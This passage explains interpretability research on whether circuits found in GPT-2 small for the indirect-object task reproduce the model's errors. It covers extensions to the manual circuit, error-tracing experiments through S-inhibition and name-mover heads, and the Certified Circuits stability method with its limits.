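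The gap persists even when errors are common in the data used for the search, so rarity alone does not explain it. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-2B got 38% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the errors. But in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

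#### How bad is 15 per cent?

Errors are a demanding test of the circuit, partly because they are the prompts on which the model's logit difference is unusually low. The parts of the model outside the circuit have therefore probably pushed towards the wrong name on many of them. Without that push, the circuit tends towards its usual, correct answer.

As a rough calculation, suppose the logit differences of the circuit and the model follow bell curves with the same average and spread, and the model is wrong on 0.9% of prompts. If the two logit differences have a correlation of 0.9, the circuit will match 99.6% of the model's correct choices but only about 54% of its errors. Matching 15% of the errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. On these assumptions, the manual circuit captures some of the variation between prompts but misses much of it. This does not show up in faithfulness,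 which compares only the averages.

#### Margins near zero

Some errors are also near-ties. If the logit for "John" is only 0.05 higher than the logit for the correct name, a tiny change could reverse the model's answer, so a circuit's failure to reproduce that error would be weak evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correct answers that had logit differences of the same size, to within 0.1. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

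Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 94.9% of these weakly preferred correct answers and 14.8% of the paired errors, so near-ties explain little of the gap. Under resampling, it matched 71.3% of the correct answers and 40.0% of the errors. It therefore chose the wrong name in 29% of the cases the model got right, not much less often than in the cases the model got wrong. Much of its higher agreement with the errors under resampling comes from making more mistakes in general.

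Increasing the weight of errors to half of the total in an ACDC search similarly lowered agreement on correct answers. Under mean ablation, it fell from 98.7% to 91.0%, while agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%.

### Restoring what the manual circuit leaves out

To find out what the manual circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues added parts of the model back to it. Each part was a head-position node, the output of one attention head at one position, such as head 0.1 at the first "Mary". The manual circuit keeps each of its 26 heads at a single position, which left 3,574 nodes that could be added.

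The search used gradients to find promising nodes, added them singly or in groups, and measured the effect of each addition on a training set with 463 errors. Its score rewarded error agreement and penalised extra nodes and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. The researchers used separate prompts to choose among the resulting circuits and removed additions that contributed little, leaving 63.

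They then tested this extension on 26,000 held-out prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The manual circuit reproduced 32 of these errors (14.22%) and the extended circuit 169 (75.11%). On the prompts the model got right, agreement fell from 99.34% with the manual circuit to 98.93% with the extended one. The extended circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct choices, so agreement over all prompts rose only from 98.6% to 98.7% and barely distinguished the two circuits.

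Adding any nodes to a circuit brings it closer to the full model, which could by itself explain the gain. To test this, the researchers also tried random extensions with a similar structure. These reproduced 17.33–41.33% of the errors, with a median of 29.33%. About a quarter of the improvement could therefore come from adding almost any comparable set of nodes, but even the best random set reproduced far fewer errors than the selected one.

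The researchers also tested whether the extension had made the circuit more likely to name the wrong person on every prompt. They left the manual circuit unchanged and added a constant to the logit of the repeated name, chosen so that correct agreement would fall as far as it had with the extension. This bias reproduced only 20.44% of the errors, so the 63 nodes carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

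### One recovered error

One of the recovered errors is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The manual circuit gives the right answer, "Sara", but GPT-2 small and the extended circuit both answer "Courtney".

In this explanation, some of the restored heads carry information from the object, "bone". This changes how the S-inhibition heads process the second "Courtney", and so changes the signal they send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it to the output. The manual circuit already included the heads that produce the error, but without the restored heads they did not receive the input that causes it.

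Zhang and colleagues tested this account on all 137 newly recovered errors:

- They took the altered part of the S-inhibition signal from the extended circuit and patched it into the name movers' queries in the manual circuit. The manual circuit then made the model's mistake on 120 of the prompts.
- They replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with its value from a prompt about a snack, as if the text said "gave a snack to". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts.
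- They repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition outputs fixed, and 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

The third result shows that the object's influence passes mostly through the S-inhibition heads, but not entirely, since 39 corrections survived. The experiments do not identify which property of a word such as "bone" matters.

The researchers also found a second route, which changes how easily the name movers can find the right name. Five heads in the first layer alter the representation of that name, which changes the keys that the name movers compare with their queries. Patching only these keys into the manual circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since the first route reproduced 120, at least 18 errors must be reproducible through either route alone.

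These experiments support uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion about kisses and necklaces. Both teams found that the object affects how well the circuit matches the model. In the kiss example the circuit makes a mistake and the model does not, while the reverse is true in the bone example. The general function proposed for the S-inhibition heads still holds, but the signal they send depends on more than which name is repeated and where.

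### Limits of the error test

The 75% figure is based on 225 errors, so chance variation in the test prompts gives it a margin of about six points either way. The improvement is far larger than that, but differences between two similar extensions could be too small to detect. In a further check on 5,200 new prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had allowed.

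The extension's benefit also depends on the ablation method. Under resampling, the extension raised error agreement from 40.89% to 60.89%, a gain of 20 points instead of 61. It also raised correct agreement, from 91.41% to 97.67%.

Even the number of errors depends on the set-up. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI, compared with about 99% in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Different prompts or stricter scoring could explain the difference. For example, requiring the right name to score higher than every other token would produce many more errors, but some of them would be failures to output a name at all.

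Reproducing errors is also not enough to establish a mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In one experiment on multiple-choice questions, they took a circuit from Qwen-2.5, a small language model, and added a fixed bias to the logit of each answer letter. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Nothing inside the circuit had changed, so the higher scores were not evidence that it explained the model's computation any better.

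### Circuits certified to be stable

Another concern is that a circuit may reflect the particular prompts used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that small changes to those prompts would not change the result. It can be added to any search method:

1. Delete each prompt from the search data at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
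3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments).
4. Keep a connection only if the evidence shows that the search would select it in more than a proportion τ of such runs.

The method also certifies connections that the search almost always rejects. It makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, none of the certified decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r prompts, where

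r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For the standard IOI task, the deletion rate p was 0.95 and τ was 0.90, which gives 9.96, so the guarantee covers nine changes. Higher deletion rates give stronger guarantees but leave less data for each search. IOI-Hard, a version with longer prompts, used a deletion rate of 0.99 for a guarantee of 42 changes. With only 100 prompts to start from, a run would have kept one on average.

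Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG and tested the circuits on "shifted" prompts, which contain added distractions. In one shifted IOI prompt, Jennifer and Nicholas go to a school, where Nicholas looks around while Jennifer talks about a snack. Nicholas then gives the snack to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. The table gives each circuit's accuracy on 100 shifted prompts per task and, in brackets, the proportion of the model's connections it contains.

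| Task | GPT-2 small | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 98% | 99% (80.0%) | 100% (48.7%) |
| IOI-Hard | 79% | 85% (30.0%) | 91% (29.7%) |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% (4.0%) | 100% (0.8%) |

The certified circuits were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones and usually much smaller. The accuracies differed by only one prompt on IOI and six on IOI-Hard. Each accuracy is the best result over a range of circuit sizes and, for the certified circuits, over several settings of p and τ as well.

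A circuit that explains GPT-2 small should be wrong where the model is wrong, but Anani and colleagues treat higher accuracy as an improvement. On IOI-Hard, the model made 21 errors and the certified circuit made nine, so the circuit cannot have reproduced more than nine of the model's errors. The ordinary circuit made 15 errors and could have reproduced up to 15 of the model's. On the shifted IOI prompts, the certified circuit reproduced neither of the model's two errors. These prompts repeat both names, like those on which Nainani and colleagues saw the manual circuit outperform the model.

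The image results show the same problem more clearly. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers, the network ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time, while its certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit was for one class, such as crocodiles, and was tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

The guarantee concerns stability, so a circuit could qualify for a certificate even if every run of the search left out the heads that carry information about the object. Two search methods could also produce different certified circuits for the same task. Certification could drop useful connections as well. If two connections can replace each other and the search picks each in half of the runs, neither reaches the threshold.

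*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing an ablation more directly. Its guarantee covers a continuous range of inputs and of values for the parts outside the circuit, so the result does not depend on one choice of replacement. According to Anani and colleagues, however, the exact verification it requires has so far restricted it to small image models, and nobody has obtained such a guarantee for the IOI circuit.
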